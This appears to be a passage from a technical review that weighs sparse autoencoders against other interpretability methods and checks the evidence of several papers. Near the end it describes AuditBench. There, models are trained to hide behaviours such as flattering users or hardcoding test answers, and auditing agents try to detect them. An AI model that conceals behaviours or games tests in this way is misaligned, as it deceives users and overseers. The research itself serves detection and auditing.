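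Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained an autoencoder with about a million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, then correlated each of a random subset of the latents with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents in the subset, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When the team inspected some of these closest matches by hand, the neuron and the latent had almost nothing in common.

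Neurons can carry information about the concept even when the correlation is low. If a neuron's output is the sum of N independent features with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√N, which is about 0.3 when N is 11. So the result shows that most latents don't correspond to a single neuron, but a latent could still correspond to a group of neurons.

Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 latents and 100 neurons, all chosen at random, and then predict their activity on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. This is good evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret in a large model, but weaker evidence that the latents are correct, because partly random autoencoders can also get high readability scores.

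### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the neurons with the directions along which activations vary most:

1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the d coordinates.
3. Find its eigenvectors, and rank them by eigenvalue, which is the variance along each one.
4. Keep as many as needed, up to d.

If the eigenvalues all differ, the principal components are unique apart from their signs, and standard software finds them without a random start. But they may not match the true features. Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart and whose activations vary independently with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first is halfway between the two features, 27 degrees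 from each, and the second is 63 degrees from both.

If the first feature has four times the variance of the second, the first principal component is only 7 degrees from the first feature. But the second component has to be perpendicular to the first component, which puts it 44 degrees from the second feature. More data wouldn't help, because PCA uses only variances and covariances. These don't distinguish a rare, strong feature from a common, weak one, so PCA can't make use of sparsity. PCA also can't identify perpendicular features that have equal variances, because the eigenvalues are then equal and any rotation fits equally well.

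Karvonen and colleagues included PCA as a baseline in SAEBench, fitting it to 200 million activations and treating every component as a latent. With all components kept, reconstruction is perfect, but nearly every latent is active on every input, so L0 is about 2,304 on Gemma-2-2B. The perfect reconstruction score therefore doesn't show whether the components are features. Keeping only the first 40 components wouldn't make PCA comparable to an autoencoder with 40 active latents, because PCA would use the same 40 directions for every input, while the autoencoder's active latents vary with the input. Liu and Han found that PCA did consistently worse than ICA on sparse probing.

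### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

If single neurons are hard to interpret, groups of neurons might be easier. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They recorded the neurons of one MLP layer on n tokens and put the results in a matrix A, with one column per token. They then approximated A as the product of two smaller matrices:

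A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z is an atom, which specifies a weight for every neuron. Each column of Y is the code for one token, and its entries can't be negative. The algorithm starts with random matrices and repeats four steps:

1. Hold Y fixed and set Z to its least-squares solution, with a small constant added for numerical stability.
2. In each atom, keep the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
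3. Hold Z fixed and multiply every entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error and can't be negative.
4. Rescale each atom and its coefficients so that the coefficients have a length of one over the whole dataset.

The factor in the third step is the square root of a ratio. For a single atom of length one, this ratio is the atom's overlap with the data divided by the current coefficient. If the overlap is 4 and the coefficient starts at 1, its next values are 2, 2.83 and 3.36, approaching 4. If the overlap is negative, the coefficient becomes zero.

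Sparse autoencoders apply sparsity by limiting how many latents are active on each input, whereas SNMF limits how many neurons belong to each atom. A 1% limit allows about 143 neurons per atom in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per MLP layer.

Requiring non-negative codes doesn't by itself make the atoms unique. If the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), every non-negative combination of them is also a non-negative combination of (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1). Limiting how many neurons each atom uses favours the true atoms in this example because each uses only one, but Shafran and colleagues don't prove this in general. In practice, the choice of starting point made little difference to their average scores, which is reassuring about the method's reliability, but different starts could still have found different atoms.

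#### Detection and steering

Shafran and colleagues ran their main experiments on a very small dataset of 200 sentences, ten written by GPT-4o-mini for each of 20 concepts. They factorised the activations on these sentences with k between 100 and 400. They compared the results with public autoencoders trained on the outputs of the same MLP layers, and with small 100-latent autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences.

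The first test measured concept detection. GPT-4o-mini described each atom from the inputs that used it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. Each sentence's similarity to the atom was that of its most similar token. The score is the logarithm of the average similarity for the fitting sentences divided by the average for the others. On Llama-3.1-8B with k = 100, the average score ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first. If the logarithms are natural, these are typical ratios of about 1.6 and 20. More than three quarters of the atoms had a positive score. SNMF generally matched or beat the public autoencoders, and it beat the small ones.

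This test is somewhat unfair to autoencoders. It compares an atom directly with the activation, so it never uses the encoder, which may have learned to ignore interference from other features. The training data may also favour SNMF over the public autoencoders, because SNMF learned its atoms from short, clean sentences written by the same model that wrote the test sentences.

The second test measured steering. Shafran and colleagues gave each model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one atom at seven strengths, in both directions, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini graded the text from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two grades at each atom's best setting. SNMF beat both kinds of autoencoder on every layer tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It also often matched or beat directions computed from labelled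 sentences.

The absolute scores were low, however, with SNMF averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 on the Llama layers. The descriptions for later layers were also based on the words that each atom directly makes more likely, so success there partly means that amplifying an atom produces those same words. This applies to the other methods too, so it doesn't explain why SNMF did better, but it makes steering weaker evidence that an atom represents a concept.

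Training small autoencoders by gradient descent can require a lot of tuning. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints to choose the baselines, and still struggled to avoid both dense and dead latents. SNMF seems to be the better choice for a few hundred sentences. But a 100-latent autoencoder trained on so little text is a poor guide to how well autoencoders work with normal amounts of data, and the public autoencoders had to represent many more than 20 concepts.

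#### Shared neurons

SNMF also shows more directly how neurons combine. In GPT-2 Large, the atoms for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons. Amplifying this group raised the logits (the model's scores for each word before it converts them to probabilities) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in one day's atom raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the logits of most other days. Because these experiments changed the network's own neurons, they are fairly good evidence that related concepts share some neurons.

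Shafran and colleagues argue that such hierarchies are a property of the network rather than the factorisation. In a broader test, they factorised the atoms again to get more general "parent" atoms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a parent promoted 46% of the words that its children promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated atoms. But the second factorisation expresses each child as a sum of parents, so we would expect them to promote similar words even if the network had no such hierarchy. A better control would apply the same procedure to a network with random weights.

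### K-SVD

SNMF has so far been tested with at most 500 atoms. K-SVD, a classical algorithm by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, can learn a dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions. It alternates between finding sparse codes and improving the atoms:

1. Start with random atoms of length one.
2. Find a code for each activation with matching pursuit, using at most k atoms.
3. For one atom, take all the activations that use it and subtract the contributions of their other atoms.
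4. Replace the atom with the single direction that best fits what remains, and update its coefficients. A singular value decomposition gives both.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other atom, then return to step 2.

For example, if two activations use an atom and subtracting the other atoms' contributions leaves (2, 1) and (4, 2), the new atom is (0.89, 0.45) and its coefficients are 2.24 and 4.47, which fit both remainders exactly. This update finds the best atom for the current choice of active latents in one step, so it needs no learning rate, unlike gradient descent.

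The original algorithm is too slow for language models. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) makes it practical by processing the data in batches of 65,536 activations, updating many atoms in parallel and reusing the overlaps between atoms. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, a full run on 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B took about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 CPU threads, compared with an estimated 30 days for the original. Run time depends heavily on the settings. At k = 80, a single batch took 338 seconds instead of 5.5, so a full run of 40 batches would take nearly four hours.

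The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries apply to both K-SVD and autoencoders because they concern the data, not the algorithm. But they don't guarantee that K-SVD finds the right dictionary, and its dictionaries sometimes clearly violated the usual conditions. With 4,096 atoms, Valentin and colleagues found a cluster of atoms that were almost identical to another atom. Such near-duplicates bring the coherence close to 1, and the coherence test then can't guarantee unique codes even with only two active latents. Learning the atoms in nested groups, as Matryoshka autoencoders do, reduced the problem.

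#### Results

On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, K-SVD beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on five of six SAEBench tests (except in one setting of sparse probing) and did worse on the sixth, automated interpretability. It was also competitive with newer autoencoders on everything but interpretability. Valentin and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate atoms explain the weak interpretability results. Another possible cause is that K-SVD allows negative coefficients. A latent might respond to one concept when it is positive and another when it is negative, so a single description would fit only half of its behaviour.

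They also compared K-SVD with TopK autoencoders on two versions of the image model DINOv2, with 384 dimensions (S) and 768 dimensions (B). Both methods used 4,096 atoms and computed the codes with matching pursuit, so the test compares the dictionaries, not the encoders. The autoencoder's score is listed first in each pair.

| Score | Model | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | DINOv2-S | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.866 / 0.942 |
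| | DINOv2-B | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.833 / 0.874 |
| Probing, one latent | DINOv2-S | 0.907 / 0.833 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.924 / 0.861 |
| | DINOv2-B | 0.924 / 0.846 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.942 / 0.926 |
| Interpretability | DINOv2-S | 0.781 / 0.796 | 0.723 / 0.817 | 0.694 / 0.803 |
| | DINOv2-B | 0.794 / 0.804 | 0.797 / 0.802 | 0.778 / 0.803 |

K-SVD had better reconstruction and interpretability at every setting, and the autoencoder did better on probing. Part of K-SVD's advantage in reconstruction probably comes from its use of negative coefficients. About half of its coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% for the autoencoder, so K-SVD could often use one atom to represent two opposite directions.

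#### What do similar scores mean?

Valentin and colleagues suggest that if two such different algorithms get similar scores, both may be close to the theoretical limit. Their reconstruction results count against this. On DINOv2-S with k = 64, K-SVD left 5.8% of the variance unexplained and the autoencoder left 13.4%, so the autoencoder can't have been near the limit unless signed codes account for the difference.

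Similar scores on the other tests may reflect the tests' limits. Partly random autoencoders also score close to trained ones on some of these tests, which does not show that random atoms are near the theoretical optimum. Two dictionaries with quite different atoms can also score the same.

Even if the two methods found the same atoms, those atoms could be wrong. K-SVD and TopK autoencoders both minimise squared error with a limit on the number of active latents. If absorption or hedging lowers the error under that limit, a better optimiser will find the absorbed or hedged dictionary more reliably. Running K-SVD on synthetic data such as SynthSAEBench would be more informative, since one could compare the learned atoms with the true features.

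K-SVD scored about the same as the autoencoders, although it uses neither gradient descent nor a one-layer encoder. If either were the main reason for the autoencoders' mediocre scores, K-SVD should have done much better, so the objective, the data or the tests probably matter more. This isn't conclusive, because matching pursuit makes errors of its own and K-SVD can also settle on a poor solution.

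K-SVD may also need more data than these experiments used. Valentin and colleagues cite a theorem in which the minimum number of samples grows with the square of the dictionary size, so using four times as many atoms raises that minimum 16-fold. They used the same 2.6 million activations for 4,096 and 16,384 atoms because reconstruction had stopped improving, but atoms can keep changing long after that point.

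### Dictionaries of stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, went further and removed the learning of atoms altogether. Each atom is an activation that the model actually produced, scaled to length one. The algorithm is:

1. Start with a few common activations.
2. Use matching pursuit to reconstruct the next activation from a fixed number of stored ones.
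3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, add the activation to the dictionary.
4. Continue through the data and remove duplicates.

The result depends on the order of the data. Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0), each code can use one atom, and τ is 0.3. If the activation (0.6, 0.8) comes next, the error is 0.64 and the algorithm stores it. Then (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, so the algorithm skips it. In the opposite order, it stores (0.8, 0.6) and skips (0.6, 0.8). Both dictionaries meet the threshold, and nothing in the method makes either one more correct.

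Another, more basic reason not to expect ITDA to recover features is that its atoms are stored activations, and an activation usually mixes many features. If 40 perpendicular features are equally active, the activation has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with each one. An atom can therefore be close to a true feature only if that feature dominates the activation.

#### Cost and accuracy

ITDA needs much less time and data than an autoencoder. A dictionary for GPT-2 small took about 8 minutes to build, compared with 2 to 8 hours for an autoencoder on similar hardware. ITDA needed about 1.2 million tokens to reach its best performance, while the autoencoders used hundreds of millions. This let Leask and colleagues build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer GPU, once they had collected a million activations.

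ITDA's loss in quality depends on the model. Leask and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activations. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU autoencoders but worse than TopK. On Gemma-2-2B, it was substantially worse than the autoencoders. More tokens wouldn't help much, since ITDA had already stopped improving, though a larger dictionary might. Leask and colleagues don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement where autoencoders are already available.

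The evidence from the largest models is limited. Collecting enough activations to run SAEBench on them was too expensive, so Leask and colleagues describe three hand-picked latents from the 70B model. One responds to the word "How", another to expressions of surprise and the third to offers of help with homework. These examples show that ITDA can find some readable latents in a very large model, but not how common they are.

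Each atom is labelled with the text and token that produced it, which is convenient but can mislead. The homework latent's label points to the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, and a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the word or the topic matters. In another example, the code for a camera patent that mentions "obtaining information" included an atom from a sentence about gathering information on childbirth.

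The labels are more useful for comparing models, which doesn't require the atoms to be true features. Two models' activations aren't directly comparable, but researchers can check whether ITDA stored the same tokens for both. Leask and colleagues used this method to match corresponding layers across separately trained copies of GPT-2 medium. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 61% for linear CKA, a standard similarity measure.

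### What the user still has to choose

None of these methods has a learning rate, but all except raw neurons require choices, such as normalisation, that can change the result. In the PCA example with two features, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation increases the angle between the first component and the first feature from 27 to 34 degrees, measured in the original units. ICA's convergence on GPT-2 also depended heavily on normalisation. ITDA's threshold τ applies to the squared error, so doubling the length of every activation has the same effect as dividing τ by four.

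The number of components, k, also matters. PCA is unusual because its first 100 components stay the same if the user asks for 200. In SNMF, changing k can change every atom. A larger k generally improved concept detection but worsened it on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The best percentage of neurons to keep is also unsettled. Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as best for both detection and steering, but 10% had a higher average detection score on four of the six Llama layers. The differences were mostly small, and 1% was at least as good for steering on every layer.

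The choice of text may matter most when the dataset is small. SNMF can't find a concept that never appears in its 200 sentences.

The table compares all the methods, where d is the number of dimensions. The compute figures come from different machines and dictionary sizes, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Guarantee | Settings left to the user | Maximum number of features | Data and compute | Largest model tested |
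|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | Fixed by the network, but needn't match features | None | Number of neurons | No fitting | Claude 3 Sonnet (size not public) |
| PCA | Unique if eigenvalues differ; finds features only if they are also perpendicular and uncorrelated | Number of components, scaling | d | 200 million activations in SAEBench | Gemma-2-2B |
| ICA | Unique if features are independent, at most one is Gaussian and there are no more than d | Number of components, normalisation, measure of non-Gaussianity, stopping rule | d in the standard form | 1 million activations per layer | Gemma 2 9B |
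| SNMF | None proved for the sparse version | Number of atoms, share of neurons kept, choice of text | No fixed limit; 500 tested | 200 sentences; about 1,500 to 3,300 iterations on average | Llama-3.1-8B |
| K-SVD (scaled) | Unique dictionary under strict conditions, but no guarantee of finding it | Number of atoms, k, batch size, any nested groups | No fixed limit; 16,384 tested | 2.6 million activations; 8 minutes on 128 CPU threads for the smallest setting | Gemma-2-2B |
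| ITDA | None | Error threshold, atoms per code, data order, any final size limit | Number of activations seen; 17,939 stored for Llama 3.1 70B | About 1 million activations; 8 minutes on GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unique dictionary under strict conditions; training succeeds only in special cases | Number of latents, sparsity, learning rate, schedules, amount of data | No fixed limit; 34 million tested | 500 million tokens in SAEBench, 4 to 16 billion in Gemma Scope; hours or more per autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet (size not public) |

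## If labels are available, is a sparse autoencoder still worth using?

All the methods so far search for features without labels that specify which concepts to find. Someone who wants a direction for one concept, and has examples with and without it, can use a much simpler method.

### Difference in means and linear probes

The difference in means is the average activation on the examples with the concept minus the average on the examples without it. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that French text adds (2, 0) to an activation, and that formal language adds (2, 2). Four texts then have these activations:

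| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Informal French | (2, 0) |
| Formal French | (4, 2) |
| Informal English | (0, 0) |
| Formal English | (2, 2) |

The French average is (3, 1) and the English average is (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which is what French adds. Formality cancels because half of each group is formal. If the French texts were all formal and the English ones all informal, the difference would be (4, 2), which mixes both features.

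The difference is a sum of features, each weighted by how much its average strength differs between the two groups. If only one feature's average differs, the result points exactly along that feature, even under superposition. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison texts. Comparing jazz texts with random texts gives a direction that contains "music" as well as "jazz", but using texts about other music as the comparison removes "music" if it is equally strong in both groups.

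A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, usually by logistic regression. It can be better for detection than the difference in means. The four texts' overlaps with (1, 0), the direction of the difference in means, are 2, 4, 0 and 2, so informal French ties with formal English. A probe can instead use the direction (1, −1), which ignores formality and gives 2, 2, 0 and 0, separating French from English.

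But the probe's direction is worse for steering (adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes). Adding (2, 0) to either English activation turns it into the matching French one, but adding a multiple of the probe's direction, (1, −1), never does.

Neither method needs much tuning. The difference in means has no settings beyond the layer and the token positions. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and the user typically chooses only the strength of one penalty. However, neither method can find a concept that nobody thought to label.

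### Classifying 113 datasets

An autoencoder's code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. The code could still make the concept easier to learn. If a few latents match the right concepts, a classifier that uses only those latents might need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence implies another. The less noisy version of sparse probing uses the same collection of tasks. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents, chosen as in sparse probing. They compared it with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

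With enough tasks and methods, some autoencoder probe will score best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored only that method on the test data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options and compared the results.

- **Plentiful, balanced data.** The procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.
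- **Scarce data.** With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, they made no meaningful difference on average.
- **Imbalanced data.** The result was the same when the share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%.
- **Noisy labels.** Flipping up to half of the training labels made the validation data unreliable, so here they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. It did no better.
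- **Shifted data.** On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, logistic regression generally did better.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A description based only on English examples would not reveal this failure.

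An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes when they used each latent's highest value over the whole text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to combine tokens. They say they used 60 datasets, but these percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the exact shares may not be reliable. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of the researchers say that throughout the project, early gains for autoencoders disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

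Autoencoders add little to a classifier in these results, but their latents could still be correct. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a network's true features might help only slightly, since a linear probe can already combine the relevant directions.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a more practically important task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, including when the request contains a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusals. The final test used different datasets and new jailbreaks. The researchers expected sparse autoencoder probes to transfer better, because a probe that relies on a few clean concepts should be less sensitive to accidental patterns in the training data.

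The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Another experiment helps to explain the gap. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered for generalisation, and no choice of latents could restore it. Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary could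 do badly with 20 latents.

The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, citing their own and other groups' negative results. They kept autoencoders as a tool, partly because one had helped them find a flaw in their data. An early version of the harmless data contained questions, while the harmful data contained only instructions. They noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the two sets so well. Removing such patterns probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed.

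### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on the same concepts. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from the public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive.

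For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
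|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The autoencoder's poor detection score seems to come mostly from the latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the autoencoder's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A suitable latent usually existed, but it wasn't the one whose description named the concept. Word counts also did well, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

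The linear probe matched the difference in means on detection but was much worse at steering, as in the French example. The difference in means had a modest advantage over the autoencoder at steering, beating it in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Both were much less effective than asking the model to mention the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better descriptions would make autoencoders useful here as well. They labelled latents with the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. A latent was labelled "baseball", for instance, if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted that tag well. They removed rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning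 method, had on AxBench, but prompting still did better.

This shows that some latents steer well when their labels are right. The comparison with LoRA is less convincing, because LoRA's score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the autoencoder was tested on the best-matched tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so the new labels were probably easier. Someone who has tagged posts for "baseball" could also use those posts to compute a difference in means. Testing that direction on the same tags would show whether the autoencoder adds anything.

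### Finding concepts nobody has named

All these tests start with a concept the researcher has already chosen. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains the negative results. In detection and steering, the concept is an input, and there are many good ways to act on it. In other tasks the concept is the output, such as finding which features of a headline make people click. A linear probe can predict clicks but doesn't show which features cause them, while an autoencoder provides thousands of candidate concepts to search.

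Their main evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, which the same five researchers wrote. The method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.
2. Use Lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, to select the latents that best predict the outcome.
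3. Have a language model describe each selected latent. The description is the hypothesis.

HypotheSAEs produced 60 hypotheses from headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, and 45 of them were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. One hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement. The method cost about as much as a standard topic model and less than a tenth as much as recent methods that rely on language models throughout. It also did better than applying its second and third steps to the raw coordinates of the embeddings, so the autoencoder contributed something.

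Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a bad description can hurt. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts where a latent fires and texts where it doesn't, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. The same difference for the described concept is at least

S − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / q

where q is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is silent, whichever is smaller. If S is 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9 and q is 0.95, the concept must make a difference of at least 0.19. If either precision or recall is only 0.6, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

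More fundamentally, discovery can tolerate errors because the researcher can check the result without the autoencoder. Once a latent has suggested "surprise", people or a language model can label the headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis directly. This works even if the latent missed half of the surprising headlines or its atom points in the wrong direction. For the same reason, success at generating hypotheses is not evidence that the latents are a network's true features.

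Later work extends the approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step to control for variables the researcher already knows about. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to find concepts that tend to occur together in a collection of texts, and reports finding more true correlations than its baselines. The latents could also group texts by style, whereas ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic.

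### Does the distinction hold up?

A probe for a known concept can also reveal something unexpected, so the line between known and unknown concepts is not sharp. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder latent that separated human from AI-written text mainly by responding to punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts in the dataset ended in a full stop more often. But they could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly. The autoencoder's remaining advantage is that it can separate several such patterns, while a probe combines them into one score.

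*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of discovery. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model. The best tool, which had another model write many passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

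The autoencoder did help in some cases. On a model that opposed AI regulation, it raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. However, two prompting tools reached 15, and a model trained to describe activations in words reached 14. On another model, which cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests, the autoencoder showed latents for competitive programming, but the agent didn't work out what they meant, so some of the failures were due to the agent. The autoencoder may also have lacked latents for the hidden behaviours, since it was a public one for Llama 3.3 and the behaviours were added later.

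Steering with differences between average activations had mixed results in the same test. Sheshadri and colleagues computed one direction by comparing openings that tend to make a model confess with ordinary openings. On the models that were easiest to audit, steering with it beat plain chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. A direction computed from honest and dishonest answers lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it made models confess to things they didn't do. So a labelled direction can help find an unlabelled behaviour, but only if the label is well chosen.

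AuditBench is evidence against the claim that autoencoders are especially good at discovery in general, but it doesn't contradict the results on hypothesis generation. Hypothesis generation relies mostly on a large dataset with a measured outcome to choose among the latents. The agent in AuditBench had no such outcome and had to guess which latents mattered.

It is less clear whether hypothesis generation needs an autoencoder or just a large set of candidate directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applied the same selection procedure to autoencoder latents, neurons and random directions on text about clinical trials. To predict a trial's sample size, Lasso kept 107 latents, 28 of the 73 eligible neurons and 408 random directions. So random directions can also pass the selection step, but there are more of them to interpret. A language model's names for the 107 latents were only moderately accurate: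 activations predicted from the names had a correlation of 0.52 with the real ones.

The number of directions kept doesn't show which set leads to better hypotheses. A more direct test would replace the autoencoder in HypotheSAEs with ICA or K-SVD, leave the other two steps unchanged, and count how many hypotheses hold up on new data. The embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so standard ICA could supply at most 1,536 components, or 3,072 candidates counting each sign separately. That may be plenty to find 20 good hypotheses.
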